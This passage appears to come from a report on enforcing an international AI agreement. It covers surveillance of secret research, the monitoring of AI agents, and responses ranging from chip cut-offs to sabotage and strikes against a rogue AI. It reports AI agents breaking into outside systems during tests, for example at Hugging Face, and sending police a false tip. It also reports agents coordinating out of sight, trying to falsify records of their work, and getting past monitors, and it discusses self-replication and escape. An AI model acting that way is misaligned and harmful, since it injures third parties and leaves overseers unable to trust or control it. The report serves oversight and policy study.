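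Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem, especially if AI can do research before an agreement begins. The chips in such a data centre could run both experiments and the AI that designs them.

Inspectors could look for AI research on chips they already monitor. Software would scan people's requests to AI models and the models' answers, and flag anything that looked like forbidden work. Users might disguise their requests, as they already do to get round companies' safety filters. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks inspectors could have high confidence in this check only if it covered virtually all chips. The authority could also let monitored chips run only approved models, but it would first have to be sure that those models couldn't do the research, and nobody can yet prove that an AI lacks an ability.

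An agreement that began early enough could keep such models from existing. Scher gives the example of a rule that caps code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and requires the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. Once capable models exist, the authority has to keep their weights from spreading, and Scher doubts that company security could protect them from a well-resourced government.

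Automating research removes one obstacle, because people have fewer legal and moral objections to constant monitoring of an AI system than of a person. An authority could record everything an AI system did while doing research at a declared site, which few human researchers would accept. It still couldn't monitor a system running on a computer it didn't know about.

### The high-tech panopticon

If a project needed only a few chips and one or two people, anyone might be running it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what it would take to stop such a threat. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

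Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be nearly impossible, and the method would spread. Threats of punishment would deter most people, but some would use the bomb whatever happened to them. Halving the number of such people would help little if one was enough to cause a disaster.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably settle the worst conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's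 population, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

Bostrom illustrates extremely effective policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them.

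The official would not need to break any codes to investigate a secret AI project, since the cameras would show what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But the cameras would not show what a computer did on its own after its owner left the room, so a person who started an automated researcher and went to bed would be hard to distinguish from anyone else who had gone to bed.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He expects the cost to fall as cameras, storage and AI get cheaper, but does not predict when it will reach that level. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing spending on crime.

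Surveillance of citizens does little to restrain governments. Bostrom includes AI among the technologies that could give states strong reasons to do something destructive, and he notes that the leader in a race to superintelligence might launch an unsafe system for fear of losing its lead. A government that ran the surveillance system could exempt its own laboratory. Bostrom therefore thinks some dangers require strong global governance as well, including the power to make unwilling states monitor their citizens.

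### How many innocent people the authority would suspect

Even very accurate surveillance produces mostly false alarms when offenders are rare. Suppose the authority watches *N* people, *v* of whom are violators. It flags a share *s* of the violators and a share *f* of everyone else. Then

share of alarms that are real = *sv* ÷ (*sv* + *f*(*N* − *v*))

Take ten violators, a system that flags 99 per cent of them, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

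| People watched | Violators flagged, on average | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 9.9 | 8 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 10 million | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 9.9 | 30 | 1 in 4 |

The system is equally accurate in all three cases. If it watched 10 million people, roughly the population of a small country, the police would have to investigate about 1,000 innocent people for each violator, compared with three if it watched 30,000 researchers.

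These numbers make it hard to act on an alarm alone. Bostrom imagines that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Someone flagged in a population of 10 million would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being guilty, which falls well short even of that standard. A second check that cleared 99 of every 100 innocent people flagged would cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100. But both checks may be wrong about the same people. The software would flag a hobbyist with eight graphics chips in the basement, and the official who reviewed the alarm would find the hobbyist suspicious too.

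The error rates in the example are generous, and nobody has measured such rates for detecting secret AI research. The system would also have to judge people repeatedly. If it judged each of the 30,000 researchers afresh every day with the same error rate, it would raise about 11,000 false alarms a year. Even with a 99 per cent chance of catching each violator, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of missing at least one of ten acting independently. One miss might be enough if a single success would be a catastrophe.

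Watching a short list works only if the violators are on it. If four of the ten were self-taught and unknown to the authority, it would catch at most six. Automated research makes unlisted violators more likely, because people would need less expertise of their own. An authority that responded by watching all software engineers, perhaps 30 million people, would again face 30,000 false alarms in a single round of checks.

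### Abuse and permanent tyranny

False alarms would be a problem even with honest officials. A dictator could use the same cameras to find opponents before they had organised, and an intolerant majority could use them to punish unusual ways of living. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and adds that people who believed they were always being recorded might become more guarded and conventional. If a world government with such powers fell to a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better alternative.

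Bostrom argues against the compromise of waiting for a clear threat before building the system, because it would take many years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made means of dictatorship that someone need only switch on. He quotes a 2013 warning by Sanchez that a government could respect the law for years and still leave behind a system that was hard to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of a later government.

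Better design might reduce the danger. Under what Bostrom calls "structured transparency", the system would operate only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a decision. Software could blur faces and hide names until an investigation required them. In one version, 100 randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymous recording, and the authorities would receive the recording and the names only if at least ten of the citizens thought it deserved investigation. Reviewing the 10,000 false alarms in the example above this way would take a million viewings.

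Bostrom sees no fundamental technical barrier to a surveillance system that is both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Officials could subvert the project while building it, or design flaws could appear after years of normal use. Other governments might copy the cameras without the safeguards. The safeguards also hinder an authority that must act quickly, because every extra permission takes time and gives someone a chance to protect their own project.

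Bostrom also argues that a careful system begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and so might reduce the overall risk of tyranny, and that some extra risk might be worth accepting for protection against easy mass destruction. Both arguments depend on how likely a black ball is. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. If he is right, the world would risk permanent tyranny to guard against a threat that would not have arrived anyway.

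Bostrom's paper gives one reason in favour of surveillance but does not weigh it against the reasons on the other side. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Critics sometimes treat the panopticon as his recommendation. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of the idea, contains some careless wording on this point, as its writer conceded to a reader.

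Narrower measures carry some of the same dangers. Scher warns that governments could use his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, though he thinks whistleblower programmes pose little such risk. Bostrom mentions a milder panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. That would spare most people, but whoever controlled the list could add a journalist to it.

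Bostrom also suggests starting with partial protections that are easier to achieve. In biology, for instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own the machines. Similarly, a few monitored data centres could rent out computing power for AI while chipmakers stopped selling advanced chips to anyone else. Researchers would lose some privacy by renting chips, but nobody would have to wear a camera. People would still have the chips they had already bought.

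## Noticing an AI system that acts without permission

An AI can run on registered chips in a declared data centre, for a company that obeys the law, and still do something nobody asked it to do. The evidence is in the records of the computers the AI runs on and the computers it reaches, so inspectors looking for hidden buildings or missing chips would not find it. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, mostly during tests that went wrong. The dates published since then indicate roughly how long it took anyone to notice.

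### What there is to monitor

Software can record an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes, and network equipment can record which outside computers it contacts. Login records show new accounts that no employee created and existing accounts that have gained new permissions. Chip use would rise if an agent started running extra copies of itself. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read this *chain of thought*.

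Only the agent's written reasoning is likely to reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But Anthropic cautions that models don't always write down everything they are thinking, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the agent has no such plan. Network and login records don't depend on what the model wrote, but they show little about why something happened. A hacking test can look much like a real attack in those records, and this similarity helped hide a real attack at OpenAI.

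### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes three earlier warnings. On 26 May, a team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw forbidden internet use. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity on the research network. The staff on call traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, investigators found signs of a takeover at administrator level. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

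Those warnings came 46, 14 and 6 days before the break-in on 11 July. The authority's first step, getting a signal, would have succeeded all three times. The problem was interpreting the signals and deciding what to do. Staff thought the hacking was innocent because the agents were taking a hacking test, and the managers responsible for incidents did not realise how much the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

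OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from a foothold on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Someone who reviewed the logs once a day could have missed the whole advance.

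METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says the removals it didn't flag didn't matter to its conclusions. The investigators had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the account of that comes from the company itself.

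### How the victim and the developer compared notes

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had already told the police but did not know who was behind it. Hugging Face knew that the intruder was an AI agent and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it could not identify the model.

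On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had kept in a storage account elsewhere. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace those details and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two cases were probably connected, and announced it on 21 July.

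The delay mattered because Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI had to stop them at their source, but didn't yet know this. On 19 July, agents in its test environment were still gaining access to more of the company's network. Agents based on another internal model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

### Months to discover, days to disclose

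A company can be late because it hasn't discovered an incident or because it hasn't told anyone. The table keeps the two delays apart.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When those affected heard from the developer | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part) |
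| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | September |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic models | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Week of 5 October | 9 October |

Where the dates allow a comparison, most of the time between an incident and its publication passed before the incident was discovered. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one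 run in 23,500. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but Anthropic published its findings six days after discovering the incidents.

Anthropic already had the records but searched them only after news from a competitor. It found the fourth incident in August, while gathering records to share with METR for an independent investigation. OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* notes that a company-wide review had missed this incident. An authority that required companies to report what they discovered would therefore have shortened only the delay between discovery and disclosure, which was the smaller one. To shorten the longer delay before discovery, it would have to require companies to search their records or search them itself.

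News of the Australian case took 12 weeks to reach the government. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website and reports that OpenAI apologised. If escalation took three months, a 12-week delay would leave almost no time to respond.

In a less serious incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police made-up information about an unsolved murder. It did so during an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked the message as spam and did not pass it on for investigation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent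 Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

### Who is in a position to notice

The developer can see the most, because it has both the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and it knows which model is running. A victim may notice sooner, as Hugging Face did, but only if it has good security staff or is lucky. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents had not noticed anything.

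Automatic defences can respond to an AI's harmful action before its developer notices it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. The library's security system removed the software after roughly an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers. Anthropic, the model's developer, still didn't know that there was anything to investigate.

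Cloud companies, which rent out computers, can see how much computing power each account uses and where its traffic goes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also misused accounts belonging to customers of two other technology companies. To a cloud company, an agent in a stolen account may look like an ordinary thief or a customer with an unusual new project. The cloud company would usually need information from the AI company to know that the agent was part of a test.

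In one case, a state was the first to notice, and it was running the test itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its usual safeguards against hacking. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* says that the model did not escape its test environment and that the institute found no resulting real-world harm. A government that had to rely on complaints from victims would have known much less about what the model did.

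Once companies sell agents to the public, many of the relevant records belong to the customers. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that many firms have little idea what their agents are doing. In the article, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says an agent may delete data or bypass a control, then report that the task went fine. The article also says, without giving a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. The Decoder provides a firmer indication, reporting that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones.

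### Reading half a billion records

After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records of its models at work. It first scanned them for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent. Claude read those, because one person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 750 working years.

The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but four is a small number to judge by. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The false police tip was discovered after this search. It was milder than the break-ins, so it doesn't contradict the result, but it shows that the company had more to find.

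Searching old records also can't stop an agent as it acts, so both companies have added monitoring that works while their agents are running. OpenAI is extending automatic checks of its models' written reasoning to all work in which the models can use tools. When a check finds something worrying, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they should pause the work. A delay of one hour would have been short enough to interrupt a break-in that took 13 hours.

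The new rule changes the second half-hour more than the first. On 27 June the staff had an alarm and decided to continue the test. Under the new rule, they must stop work unless they can establish that the alarm is false. False alarms become more disruptive because each one can now halt work, and staff who had to resolve dozens a day might soon start looking for reasons to dismiss them.

OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover this claim. It is also easier to build a monitor that catches a known attack than a new one.

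Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents, with mixed results. Those that can block an action immediately caught the behaviour reliably. A different kind of filter, included with one of its coding products, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reviews the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it treated the model's written statement that everything was a simulation as true. Checking that statement against the network records might have helped, since the traffic was going to the internet.

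### How far tests can predict behaviour

All four break-ins by Anthropic's models happened during pre-release tests. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The company initially described the first three incidents as mainly operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had shown biased reasoning by explaining away signs that the internet was real.

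For Mythos 5, Anthropic reran parts of the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but did not change its actions much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran that case, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it had probably stopped the first time by luck.

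Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, with a task that had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, so the 30 per cent figure could be too high or too low for a real network.

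### A more capable system

These incidents are better evidence about today's monitoring than about what a far more capable AI would do, partly because they happened under unusual conditions. The companies had switched off safeguards that their released products have, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its released products could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. But an authority would worry most about new, unreleased models, which are the ones that companies test without safeguards. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

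The agents also stayed close to their assignments. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own or tried to conceal what they had done. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and many had a task that was probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 22 per cent accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer they worked. Monitors could therefore start with long runs on unsolved tasks, though an AI trying to gain power might not follow this pattern.

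It might also take more care over its records. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automatic graders rather than people. Such logs are safest on separate equipment that the AI can't alter. Cankaya's network taps, designed to stop a dishonest owner from changing past records, could serve that purpose too.

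The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only incidents that somebody found. The Hugging Face attack was hard to overlook because it involved hundreds of agents and thousands of recorded actions. A more capable AI might need far fewer of both. Better monitors might also catch what today's monitors miss, and nobody knows whether monitors or the AIs they monitor will improve faster.

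The incidents provide the least evidence about *self-replication*, in which an AI copies itself to other computers and keeps running there. The AI would have to obtain its own weights, pay for or steal enough computing power, and keep the copies running without anyone shutting them down. Some of the agents showed parts of the ability to get computing power. OpenAI's agents gained control of other people's machines, and Mythos 5 tried to get money to buy a phone number, failed, and found a way to open an account without one. Anthropic says that its models did not copy themselves out in any of the first three incidents. If an AI did copy itself out, the developer's monitors would no longer record what the copy was doing, and discovery would depend on the owners of the computers it had moved to.

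## Stopping what has been found

Hugging Face could lock the intruding AI agents out of its own systems without knowing whose they were. But an authority that wants to stop a project at its source has to know who is running it, and it needs better evidence the more force it plans to use.

### From a finding to a response

Suppose satellite images show new cooling equipment on a warehouse beside a military base. The authority could check chip records or wait for more images to confirm its suspicion that the warehouse holds AI chips, but either would take time. Asking to visit would be quicker, but it would warn the owner, who could refuse on grounds of military secrecy whether or not the chips were there. The refusal would therefore prove little, and any chips would keep running during the argument.

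The authority also has to work out who is responsible. The warehouse may belong to a front company, and a cyberattack may come from stolen computers in a dozen countries. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants badly needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. They did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second turn, about a week later in game time. The organisers chose that delay, but it is close to the nine days OpenAI took to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

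Advisers who blamed a rival state that week might have retaliated against a country whose help they needed. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's code and communications, which would make such mistakes more likely.

Governments then have to agree on a response, and the best evidence is often the hardest to share. If an informant had reported the warehouse, showing the proof to every member government might get the informant killed. The accused government will also offer an innocent explanation, which may be true. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, imagines the United States noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud service.

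Even after deciding to stop a project, the authority may not know enough to act well. If it had found 15 of the project's 20 sites, it could close those and risk alerting staff at the other five, or keep searching while work continued at all 20.

### The means, from an order to an attack

The times in this table are rough judgements and assume that somebody has already decided to act.

| Measure | Who can use it today | Time to take effect | Most useful against |
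|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a developer | The developer's own government, as far as its law allows | Hours if the developer obeys, months if it goes to court | Declared developers, and AIs still under a developer's control |
| Withdrawal of cloud service | The cloud company or its government | Minutes to hours | Small groups and AIs on rented chips |
| Cutting off chips and parts | Governments of the countries in the supply chain | Months to years | Covert projects that still need to grow |
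| Remote disabling of chips | No government is publicly known to have this power over the chips now in use | Seconds to weeks, depending on the design | Any project with suitably equipped chips |
| Sanctions | Governments, alone or together | Months to years | States and companies that depend on foreign trade |
| Sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Hours if they have prepared, otherwise months | Large projects, covert or declared |
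| Military attack | States with long-range weapons | Hours to days | Large projects at known sites |

An order is fast because the developer can switch off its own machines. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the American government does, so it could probably enforce an order more easily. In early 2025, RAND asked 24 American experts to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes. They became more sceptical over three rounds of questions, and RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concludes that comprehensive federal action is unlikely in the near term. The break-ins of 2026 happened after the survey and may have changed some minds.

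If an AI no longer obeys its developer, the developer can't carry out an order to stop it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency shutdown systems, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them.

A cloud company can close a suspicious account without knowing who is behind it. That makes closing accounts the best quick response to a small group or an escaped AI, which may be unable to run a large model without a cloud service. But the user may already have an account with another company, so cloud companies would have to share warnings within hours. Closing accounts does nothing against a state that owns its chips.

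Cutting off the supply of chips takes longer. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That would keep a project from growing, but one that already had 100,000 chips could still finish its training run. Smugglers can also evade such controls, as they have evaded the American ones.

An authority could remotely disable chips that a project already has. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a proposal to stop a dangerous AI through its hardware, on the grounds that a program without a body would struggle to prevent this. A chip could be built to shut down on command, but a covert project could block the command by keeping its chips offline. A chip that needed a new digital licence every week would stop working if it stayed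 offline, but that could take up to a week. Whoever held the licence keys could also shut down hospitals and banks. Few governments would buy chips that a rival could switch off, and anyone who stole the keys, including an AI, could issue their own licences.

Sanctions may persuade a government that values the trade and banking they disrupt, but the pressure takes months to build, and a project could finish in that time. A small group may have no foreign assets to freeze.

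Sabotage and military attack don't need the owner's cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja think leading AI projects are vulnerable to both, because security at most companies is lax and their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground. They were writing about projects with billions of dollars of hardware, and a missile would be poorly suited to attacking three servers in an office block.

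### How sure an authority needs to be

An authority can detect a violation and still prefer to do nothing. Let *p* be the probability that its accusation is true, *H* the harm the project would do, and *s* the chance that a response would stop it. Responding costs *C*, and a false accusation costs a further *F*. On average, a response prevents *psH* of harm and costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*F*. It is therefore worthwhile if

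*p* > (*C* + *F*) ÷ (*sH* + *F*)

The table applies this to a project that would do 100 units of harm. All the inputs are invented.

| Response | Chance of stopping the project | Cost | Extra cost if the accusation is false | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for an inspection | 10% | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| Cutting off chips | 30% | 5 | 5 | 29% |
| Attack on an exposed site | 80% | 20 | 30 | 45% |
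| Attack on a fortified site | 30% | 20 | 30 | 83% |

Attacking the fortified site would require much stronger evidence because the attack would probably fail. If the chance of success fell below 20 per cent, an attack would not be worthwhile even with certain proof of the violation.

Collecting that evidence takes time. Suppose the authority begins with a 10 per cent suspicion, and each month brings an independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the project is real. Its confidence would rise to 25 per cent after one month, then to 50, 75 and 90 per cent. It could demand an inspection after one month and attack an exposed site after two, but it would have to wait four months to attack a fortified one. If escalation takes three months on average, waiting the two extra months to attack a fortified site would halve the chance of acting in time.

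One state may also suffer all the retaliation for an attack that benefits many. If ten states benefit equally from stopping the project but only one carries out the attack, that state counts only the 10 units of harm it would avoid itself. It would then not attack even the exposed site, though all ten together would want it to. Each state might sincerely support enforcement but wait for another to act first.

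A false accusation can ruin an honest company or expose an informant. A mistaken attack would kill people and might provoke retaliation. It would also make governments slower to believe the authority's next warning, which might be true. An offender who understands these risks may expect the authority to hesitate and so ignore its threats. An agreement could make some mild responses automatic, such as stopping chip deliveries when a site refuses inspectors. Nobody would then need the courage to order them in a crisis, but false alarms would trigger them too.

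### Deterrence through sabotage

Rival states might stop one another's projects without any shared authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). A state that alone controlled a superintelligent AI might invent weapons fast enough to overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust it to be kind, so they would rather wreck its project first. If the leading state expects this, it has a reason not to attempt the project.

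Sabotage would begin with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run, and could progress to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Under MAIM, the sabotage itself prevents the rival from succeeding, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can deter a project even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

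Rivals would have to see one another's projects well enough to know when to intervene. Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centres would suffice, because a new algorithm or a better way to learn from data could matter more. He mentions Washington's surprise in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but the same spies could steal the rival's methods, so each side would have good reason to keep them out.

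Critics also object that AI has no clear *red line*, a threshold that everyone knows will provoke a response if crossed. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and argue that vague lines can also work. Nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

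The power grid is an easier case because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas research becomes autonomous gradually. People still directed the work during Anthropic's recent speed-up, so a rival that followed the proposed threshold would not yet have intervened. The rival would also have had trouble measuring the speed-up without METR's access to internal data.

Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states with better access to one another's projects could agree on earlier red lines. That may be right, but MAIM would then depend on the inspections it is supposed to help bring about.

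Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 US policy review saying that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might accept the risk of American dominance rather than provoke one. Arnold fears the opposite mistake, in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. They want states to discuss red lines and agree on gradual steps before any attack, so that governments have some warning before missiles become an option. Agreed steps could prevent some misunderstandings, but they would not help a government that had correctly understood its rival and wanted to win.

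Owners could also defend their projects by building underground, spreading the work over many sites or rebuilding after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fortification to take resources away from research and to show rivals that the owner has hostile intentions. Those rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". This answers the objection that owners could fortify without consequences, but it largely concedes that fortification could lead to war.

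A related difficulty, according to Barnett and Scher, is that security would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. A company cannot easily design security that keeps out everyone except foreign intelligence services.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a simpler problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, but continuing gives it some chance of success. Deterrence therefore requires either an extra penalty for continuing or sabotage that almost never fails. In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend a more modest goal than preventing superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined state, because rivals could threaten its riskiest methods most severely and so push it towards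 safer ones.

Other RAND researchers would rely less on attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. This approach might reduce the risk of war during the race, but it would not stop the dangerous project, so it could succeed only if people could survive what the project produced.

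MAIM would do little against a small group that a state can't find, or an AI acting without permission. The threat of losing the data centre it came from may not deter an AI, especially if it has already left.

### An AI that has already spread

No AI system is known to have copied itself across the world's computers. If one did, and the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 128 during the week that RAND's players waited to learn who had attacked them.

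In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do about an AI that was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considers three measures that could have global reach and one country might carry out at short notice. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be important to any wider strategy.

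The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold. Nobody can know the full effect without trying it.

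Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions might damage the electricity grid more than the AI. People would lose power and communications, and an AI with protected machines or backups could recover and face a much weaker opponent. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option.

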